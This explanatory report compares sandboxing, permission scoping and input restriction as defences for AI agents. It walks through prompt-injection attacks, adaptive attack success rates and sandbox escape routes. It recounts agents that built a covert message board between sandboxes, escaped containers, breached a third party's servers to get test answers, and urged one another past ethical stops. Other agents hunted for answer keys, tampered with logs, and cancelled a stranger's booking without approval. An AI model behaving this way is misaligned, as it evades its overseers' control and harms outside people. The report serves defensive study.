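# Sandboxing and permission scoping compared with trusted-input restrictions as defences for AI agents

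## How an agent with tools can be made to do harm

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as write answers. It acts by calling tools, which are functions such as a shell, a web fetch, a database query or an e-mail sender. Companies use agents to write code, update customer records and work through inboxes, often with nobody watching each step. The same tools can delete a database or mail private files to a stranger. Containment reduces this danger by using sandboxing and permission scoping to limit what an agent can reach and do. Input restriction reduces it by letting the agent read only content from approved sources or authors. How useful each defence is depends on how agents come to do harm.

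### The agent loop

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state between turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A bare language model takes one input and returns one output, so a filter on each side covers it, whereas an agent continues to take in information and act over many steps.

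Take an agent that sorts incoming issues for an open-source software project. An issue is a bug report or a request, and anyone with an account on the hosting site can file one. The maintainers want the agent to label each new issue, find duplicates and alert the right person to urgent ones. They give it tools to search and edit issues, to read the project's code, and to run that code in a shell so that it can check whether a bug is real. For each new issue the loop runs like this:

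1. The software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the developer's standing instructions, the maintainers' request, a description of each tool and the text of the issue.
2. The model reads the context and writes a reply. The reply may propose a tool call, for instance a search of older issues for the same error message.
3. The software executes the call. The model itself only produces text, and every effect on the outside world comes from this surrounding program.
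4. The software adds the result to the context and the model reads the whole again. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call in it.

Outside text enters at steps 1 and 4, where input restriction applies. Containment applies at step 3 by limiting what the executed call can access.

### Why injected text works

A language model reads its context as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes, so the maintainers' request and a stranger's bug report are part of the same sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the parts different weight, but the marks are also tokens, and the model's learned tendency to follow them can fail. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to models following instructions in content, which is also what makes them useful. They cannot reliably rank those instructions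 by source. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads while working. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an e-mail with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and doesn't need to target anyone in particular.

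The issue-sorting agent is vulnerable in the same way, because strangers write much of its context. Willison describes a real case involving GitHub's official connector. A connector is software that links an agent to an outside service and brings that service's data into the model's context, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). This one connector let an agent read public issues that an attacker might have filed, look into private repositories and publish what it found. The essay's title refers to this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

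Direct injection comes through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a supplied prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt included, among routine set-up steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The defences inside the model relied on the user's instructions reflecting what the user wanted, and here they did not. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too.

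### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse occurs when someone directs an agent to do something harmful, either from malice or because they do not understand the command they request. Model misbehaviour covers harmful actions that nobody requested. External attackers work through tools, files or the network, using both prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

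Model misbehaviour is probably the least familiar of these. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. None of these cases involved text written by an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases: in four security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third parties' systems after a misconfiguration connected a simulation meant to be offline to the internet. Greater capability does not clearly reduce this risk, because more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

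All three sources apply to the issue-sorting agent. A maintainer in a hurry might tell it to close every issue older than a year, and lose hundreds of valid reports. The agent might decide by itself to shorten the backlog quickly by merging issues that have little in common. Or a stranger might file an issue with instructions hidden in it. Only the last case involves hostile text, so a defence that only keeps hostile text away from the model would not prevent the first two.

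Anthropic also splits the risk of any deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The second is usually called the blast radius, meaning the most damage an agent could do if an attacker hijacked it or it went wrong. Training has made failures less likely, but the blast radius grows with every tool and permission an owner adds.

### How far training gets

Prompt injection would stop mattering if models always ignored injected instructions, and they have made substantial progress towards that. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that measures how often attackers can inject instructions into an agent. Anthropic reports that attackers on this benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. An older model, Claude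 Opus 4.5, did far worse on a Gray Swan test, though still better than its rivals. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

A failure rate of 0.1% is very low for one attempt, but attackers can try again. For example, anyone can submit attempts through a public issue tracker with almost no effort. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.001, this is 9.5% for 100 attempts and about 63% for 1,000.

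Measurements show that real attempts are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 attempts, where independence predicts 9.5%. For Opus 4.5, independence predicts 99% after 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. Differences in difficulty between scenarios would explain why the measured rates are lower than predicted. If 2% of attempts succeed in one scenario out of twenty and none succeed in the other nineteen, the average is still 0.1% per attempt, but the attacker can never succeed in more than 5% of the scenarios. Other effects push the rate up. An attacker who learns from failures has better odds on the next try, and a text that works on one copy of a model will tend to work on other copies, so a thousand identical e-mails might produce no breaches or several hundred. The 63% illustrates how small rates accumulate, but it does not predict what would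 happen to any actual project.

The success rate for a single attempt depends on who is attacking. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. (In a jailbreak, the user personally tries to get a model to break its developer's rules.) Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but the defences' designers had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks or generic algorithms with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead fitted the attack to the defence, using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

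The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences use prompting alone, either marking off trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Four of the defences were separate detector models that screen text for injections. The search got past three of them in more than 90% of cases and past the most resistant, PIGuard, in 71%. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time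 when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

The study's conditions favoured the attackers, who had ample computing power and, against detectors, access to the confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the rates between defences, and they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. All 12 defences depend at some point on how a model responds to hostile text. The study did not test controls that hold regardless of what the model does.

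Anthropic has since changed what it reports. In its September 2026 system card, it cites the study to warn against relying on fixed sets of attacks, though the card includes one such set. Gray Swan's newer benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked across several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of cases after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The best model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Such a benchmark needs updating. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. By September the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

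The adaptive tests in the same card are harsher. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. It later built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both with and without probes, a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The table covers models with extended thinking switched on. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

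| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

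The attacker trained on the same scenarios it was then tested on, which real attackers can rarely do, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test. The figures for Fable 5.1 are also weak evidence about that model itself. In the stronger test, a separate safety classifier passed about 64% of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these may have been easier cases because the classifier had let them through. Attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves. The table does show that changing only the attacker can greatly change the measured success rate, which for Opus 5 rose from under 3% of attempts to over 90%.

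The strong results also do not carry over to every setting or developer. In a browser test using attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none succeeded with the company's full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's replacement in November. There is less evidence about other companies' models. A comparison by the technology news site VentureBeat in mid-2026 found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of environment, OpenAI for one and Google for none. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An owner who gives an agent powerful tools should therefore plan for occasional successful attacks.

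### The two strategies

Containment limits what an agent can reach and do, through sandboxing and permission scoping. A sandbox is an environment, enforced from outside the model, that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Permission scoping limits which operations the agent may perform, on which of the resources it can reach, and for whom. It can include requiring a person to approve certain steps. For the issue-sorting agent, a sandbox might hold a copy of the code and no credentials, with an egress allowlist of the network destinations to which the environment may send data. Scoped permissions might let the agent add labels and comments in this one project, and refuse any call to delete an issue or open a private repository. These limits apply whether a stranger, a careless maintainer or the model itself causes a bad call. For example, Anthropic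 points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never held them. The agent can still misuse the permissions it has, such as by putting the wrong label on every issue in the project.

Input restriction lets the agent read only content from sources or authors on an approved list, the input allowlist. An egress allowlist, which limits where data may go, is a form of containment instead. The maintainers could set the issue-sorting agent to read only issues from themselves and from contributors they know, and have a person look at the rest first. As long as the software enforces the list and nothing hostile gets into the approved content, an attacker's text never reaches the model, so the defence doesn't depend on the model resisting it. The restriction doesn't protect against a bad instruction from a maintainer or a mistake by the model. It also makes the agent much less useful,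 because many of a public project's bug reports come from strangers, and the maintainers wanted help with those reports.

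## Sandboxing: limiting what an agent can reach

Sandboxes address a problem older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Computer scientists already knew how to stop the program from reading or changing anything the customer had not given it access to, but Lampson worried that it might pass the data it did receive to its author. The confinement problem is to constrain a running program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Such leaks are harder to notice than wrong results because they usually leave no sign.

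### From confinement to sandboxes

Lampson listed several ways a confined program could leak information. It could write to a file that the program's author can read, or send a message to another process. It could also hide information in the bill for its work, or signal another program by varying the load on the machine. He sorted these paths into three types: storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

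The simplest rule Lampson considered is total isolation, under which a confined program never calls another program. He rejected it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His replacement, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program only if that program is also confined, or if the customer trusts it not to leak data or help others leak it. He added a second rule, masking, under which the caller determines everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. If masking takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how much data a covert channel carries.

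The issue-sorting agent has the same problem, because running the project's code usually requires downloading software packages. Under the transitivity rule, maintainers who let the sandbox contact a package server are trusting that nobody can use that server to send data out.

A sandbox for agents must prevent damage as well as confine the agent. It differs from an instruction because something outside the model enforces its limits. If the developer tells the agent to stay in the project folder, the model usually complies, but a sandbox makes any attempt to open another folder fail, whatever the model has written. Lampson observed that being confined "is not an intrinsic property of a program", since someone imposes it when the program runs. The same model can therefore run confined in one product and unconfined in another.

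A sandbox limits only what runs inside it. When the agent calls a tool that edits an issue on a hosting site, the edit happens on the site's servers, and only the account's permissions restrict it.

### Four layers of isolation

Programs open files and network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls and how much of that kernel the agent's code can reach.

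The lightest kind is an operating-system process sandbox. The agent's code runs as an ordinary program, and the machine's kernel blocks any request a policy forbids. For Claude Code, Anthropic uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A process sandbox starts almost instantly, and the agent can use the programs the developer has already installed. But the agent's code makes requests directly to the kernel that protects everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw or a gap in the policy can expose all of it.

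A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but the program still uses the host machine's kernel, which enforces the separation. Containers take a little longer to start than process sandboxes, and someone has to build and update the software image each one runs from. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes them as a common way to isolate agents. They share the main weakness of process sandboxes, which is that a flaw in the host kernel can let a program escape. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which sketches a system for overseeing coding agents, notes that even containers running without administrator rights have had known vulnerabilities. Its design uses containers only for work on graphics processors, which are awkward to connect to a virtual machine.

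gVisor, a system developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, hence the name "user-space kernel", and it answers most of the container's system calls itself. The agent's code therefore touches much less of the host kernel, and an attacker would normally have to defeat gVisor before attacking the host. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some that need unusual kernel features do not run at all.

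A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host, with help from the processor's hardware. An agent that takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor. This is the strongest of the four layers, but it uses the most computing resources because each machine boots a full operating system and needs its own memory. Sharing files and devices with it also takes more work.

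Developers can nest these layers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model with shell access can break out of a container. The container sits inside an outer sandbox that has no known vulnerabilities and holds a secret string, so a model that escapes reaches the string rather than a real system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which released the benchmark, found that advanced models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes when told to try. Owners therefore cannot count on a model to overlook such mistakes. The scenarios all contain a known kind of weakness, so the results provide little evidence about whether models could escape a well-configured container with current software.

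### Files, network and credentials

Whatever the layer, the owner still has to decide what to let in and out. File boundaries determine which folders the agent's code can access and what it can do there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, offers three modes for a shared folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. *Steerability via constraints* describes a design in which the sandbox has read-only access to the original code. The agent makes and edits its own copy, and cannot write back to the original. If the issue-sorting agent worked this way, it could damage only its own copy of the project's code.

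A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so Anthropic recommends that software that checks file paths find out where a link leads before checking whether that location is allowed.

An egress allowlist similarly controls network access. The sandbox sends outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that relays requests, and the proxy refuses any destination not on the list. The issue-sorting agent might need only the package server and the code-hosting site. *Steerability via constraints* puts its containers and virtual machines behind a single gate, so there is only one set of network rules to maintain. Without such a gate, an agent that reads a private file and follows a hostile instruction can send the file anywhere.

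Credentials can stay outside the sandbox. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a session token with narrower rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to keep the models' API keys outside the test environment. File and network limits protect credentials even when the model is fooled. The model was fooled in a phishing exercise with Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that only such limits would have worked.

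### Three designs, and OpenAI's Codex

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its main agent products, depending largely on where the code runs and how much the typical user understands about it.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
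| Cost of starting | Starting a container | Very low | Booting a full virtual machine |
| What the user has to understand | Nothing | Shell commands | Nothing |
| Blast radius | The container | The local workspace | The folder the user shares |

The chat service claude.ai can write code and run it in a container rather than on the user's computer, and the container's files last only for the session. This leaves little for a hijacked agent to damage, but it also limits what the agent can do, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's own files. Anthropic's main concern was protecting its servers and keeping customers' sessions apart. Most of the security work before launch went into conventional measures such as network configuration and authentication between internal services.

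Claude Code needs the developer's files, shell and network to be useful. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before every write, command or network request, and within weeks users were paying less attention to the requests. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, which allows reads, limits writes to the workspace and blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but it does show that a sandbox can make an agent more convenient as well as safer, because an agent that can do less harm needs less supervision. Anthropic also published the sandbox's source code so that others can inspect it.

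The design leaves some gaps. The agent can read more widely than it can write, so keeping files private depends largely on the network block. A process outside the sandbox also determines whether each command runs inside it, and an injected instruction or a careless approval can cause a command to run without protection.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly runs commands by default in an operating-system sandbox that allows writes in the workspace and blocks network access. OpenAI also recommends an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks tool calls that need extra permissions and blocks the risky ones or prompts the user.

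Cowork is for people who mostly do not read shell commands, so asking them to approve exceptions would protect very little. Anthropic instead chose an always-on boundary, a virtual machine with its own kernel and file system. The machine can access only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings. In the original design, the agent loop also ran inside the machine, and no outside process could grant an exception.

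This proved impractical, because any failure while the virtual machine started made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach. It also moved out the connectors that run on the user's computer. These were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed other local programs such as databases. Administrators now decide which of these connectors to allow, as they would with any other software. The virtual machine does not limit what these connectors do, so installing several of them gives Cowork a larger blast radius than the table shows.

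### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A sandbox without an internet connection can still be connected to something that has one. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. In one test, ExploitGym, agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. Each agent worked in a separate container, and most were supposed to work alone. So that agents could install software, OpenAI gave the containers access to Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and kept copies for the containers.

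The problem began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the service, with permission to write files. The package cache became a message board that linked sandboxes OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them send internet requests through Artifactory, and they later shared the method on the board.

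An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call judged that the test could continue. Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory on June 26, and on July 4 their traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. The people leading the response did not yet understand how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had found a new place in the service to leave messages and a new way to reach the internet.

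OpenAI's technical report says that on July 9 an agent escaped its sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine hosting it, and that a second agent did the same that night. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet directly, but it then got around them through Artifactory, a shared service.

The agents were trying to get answers to the test and targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source. Between July 10 and 13, they used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of the company's production servers and copy four private code repositories. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests in response to an alert that day and disclosed its part in the incident on July 21.

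No outside attacker was involved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898 in the test) that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents already had the secret string but wrongly believed that the grading software also checked how they had got it.

The message board also changed how agents behaved. One agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure outside the test. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents recognised the activity as unethical and refused to join, but the rest continued.

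OpenAI broke Lampson's transitivity rule by confining the agents' code but letting it call an unconfined program. That program could store what one agent wrote, show it to another and reach the internet. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion, that banning direct internet access is not enough when the sandbox can reach shared services with their own internet connections.

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without fixing a Linux kernel vulnerability that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's technical report confirms that on July 19 agents used a recent, public kernel vulnerability to get out of a container and take over the machine running it. Patching the kernel promptly would have closed that route, but it would not have helped against the unknown flaws in Artifactory.

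OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that research environment. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls for the sandbox and the wider cluster, intending that the failure of one control should no longer open a path to the internet. These changes had not ended the problem by late September. Green reports that OpenAI then paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to contact a chatbot elsewhere. DNS is easy to leave open because almost every networked program uses it.

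### Approved destinations

The safety of an egress allowlist depends on what each destination on it can do. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so the API's address was on the allowlist. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

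Every part of the sandbox had worked as designed, but the files still reached the attacker because approving Anthropic's API had also approved uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as granting a capability, because an agent that can reach an address can use every function available there.

The fix was a second proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's software.

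This is a limited form of Lampson's masking. The sandbox's owner now fixes which account receives the data, but the agent still decides what to send. The proxy's location is also a drawback, because a control inside a virtual machine may fail if the agent takes over that machine's operating system. Anthropic enforces two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms from outside the guest operating system, so those two would survive such a takeover.

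The same reasoning applies to the issue-sorting agent. If the maintainers allow all traffic to the code-hosting site so that the agent can download code, they also allow anything the site lets a visitor publish. They could narrow the entry to downloads from their own project, but this takes more effort to set up and may break when the site changes.

### Files that outside programs use

Code running in a sandbox can still affect the system outside it by writing files that trusted programs act on. Developers give an agent a workspace so that they can use what it writes, and their editors, build tools and other programs often read the same folder. Some of these programs treat certain files as instructions, and they run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

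Something close to this happened during the OpenAI incident. An agent replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with its own version in an attempt to get the target system in its test to load it. If OpenAI's infrastructure had then created or restarted such a target, it could have run the agent's image automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

Claude Code had a related weakness at start-up. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded someone else's project, and Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Settings written by an attacker could make it run the attacker's code. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a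 project's configuration.

The read-only design in *Steerability via constraints* reduces this risk for the original project because the agent cannot write to it directly. Someone still has to copy useful changes into it. The open-source project's maintainers could review those changes as they would a stranger's contribution, before any of their own tools open the files.

### What monitoring cannot see

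Companies often protect their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches running programs for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the EDR, which detected all of Cowork as a single process.

Anthropic addresses this by letting administrators retrieve logs of what happened in the machine. The company acknowledges that these logs do not provide the live monitoring some businesses need for compliance. Logs retrieved after a leak can help an investigation but cannot prevent the leak.

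Putting the monitor inside the sandbox creates a different problem, because the agent may be able to interfere with it. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) write in *Airlock* that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. A monitor works best where it can see the agent's activity but the agent cannot alter the monitor. The sandbox boundary is one such place. In *Steerability via constraints*, every message between the sandbox and the model passes through a layer that can record or change it.

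Anthropic now applies a similar idea to its own cybersecurity evaluations. A classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on the ExploitGym tests. In a later analysis, OpenAI found that the current version of its monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Because the developers had already studied this behaviour, the analysis may overstate how well the monitor would deal with something new.

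### How much a sandbox can hold

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the standard isolation software used across its products, namely hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that filters system calls), had all been dependable. The failures came from software Anthropic had written around these components, especially the proxy that let the Cowork upload through. Established components have survived years of attacks, and Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of building their own.

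OpenAI's experience two months later only partly fits this advice. Artifactory was an established commercial product that OpenAI had not written, but its makers built it to distribute software packages. Its record in that job may not have tested it as part of a security boundary against highly capable agents, which is how OpenAI was using it.

In August, Anthropic described a review of its recent internal evaluations. Where it had used its own sandbox tools, it found no case in which a model broke out of the sandbox. Models had exploited configuration mistakes, but without compromising outside systems. Anthropic still moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and it now has unreleased models search its virtual machines for weaknesses. Assessments later in the year were less favourable. Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, conclude from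 reviews of incidents that determined agents can escape processes, containers and virtual machines.

The proposed design, Airlock, pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all the agent's network and storage traffic. The processor's hardware isolates both machines from each other and from the host, which no longer takes part in this traffic. Airlock requires changes to the processor's firmware and to the kernels of both machines, so it takes much more work than switching on an existing sandbox.

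These accounts are easier to reconcile if we consider the kind of agent each one describes. Anthropic's May conclusions came from products in ordinary use, where the typical threat is a hijacked assistant. OpenAI's incident involved models with strong hacking skills, reduced safeguards and tasks that rewarded breaking into things, and the agents had weeks to share discoveries. An office assistant that reads a hostile e-mail is much less likely to find an unknown flaw in a hypervisor, but it may still use an opening that somebody has left.

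Anthropic has measured how often its models escape their sandboxes. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help them finish. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that the test used 26 flawed sandboxes, including process sandboxes, containers, gVisor and virtual machines, in more than 1,700 scenarios. Some tasks added urgency or asked the model to search for something, but none told it to leave the sandbox or authorised it to use what lay outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounded each flawed one.

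The newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside the sandbox or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Claude Mythos 5. Training therefore seems to have greatly improved what models do after they get out, but they still often try to get out. Anthropic has not fully established what caused the improvement.

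Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the system prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report a lack of permission. For the newest models, they fell to about 2% or less. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands, unjustified use fell to zero in five of the models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

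These rates come from sandboxes that already had a flaw, and from models running without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so they do not show how often a deployed agent escapes. However, they illustrate why an instruction cannot replace a boundary. If the 2% rate held over a thousand tasks in a flawed sandbox, about twenty would still involve an attempt to reach outside. Anthropic itself warns that none of these measures replaces configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

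Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false. In the misconfigured evaluations it disclosed in July, Claude had read that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox.

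## Permission scoping: limiting what an agent may do with what it can reach

A sandbox would not have prevented an incident that Australian media reported in August 2026. A man whose AI assistant was booking his gym classes asked it to move him up a waitlist. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found that the booking system let customers cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list. It had already used a flaw in the system to book classes months beyond the normal limit. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to April 30 and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. According to ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it.

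The agent used an interface it was supposed to use, and CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, argues that no isolation boundary would have stopped it. Its permissions limited which endpoint (address on the booking service) it could call, but not whose reservation it could change.

Permission scoping can fill this gap by also limiting whose records an agent may change. CoSAI recommends rules that tie every action to a principal (the person or agent acting), a resource and a condition. At the gym, such a rule might let the customer's agent cancel that customer's own bookings until the class starts.

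The booking service was the natural place to enforce that rule, because it recorded who owned each booking and could have applied the rule to every visitor. The agent's owner could also have enforced it in the software that executes tool calls, by refusing to cancel any booking that was not on the customer's list. This takes more work, and the owner has to realise that the service lacks the check.

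### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The main ideas behind permission scoping existed long before language models. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles for protecting information in computers. One was least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Another was complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A programmer usually knows which files a payroll program will open, but an agent chooses its steps while it works, so someone has to predict which permissions it will need.

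Norm Hardy described a related problem in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records because the system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two parties and had no way to distinguish which one it was using.

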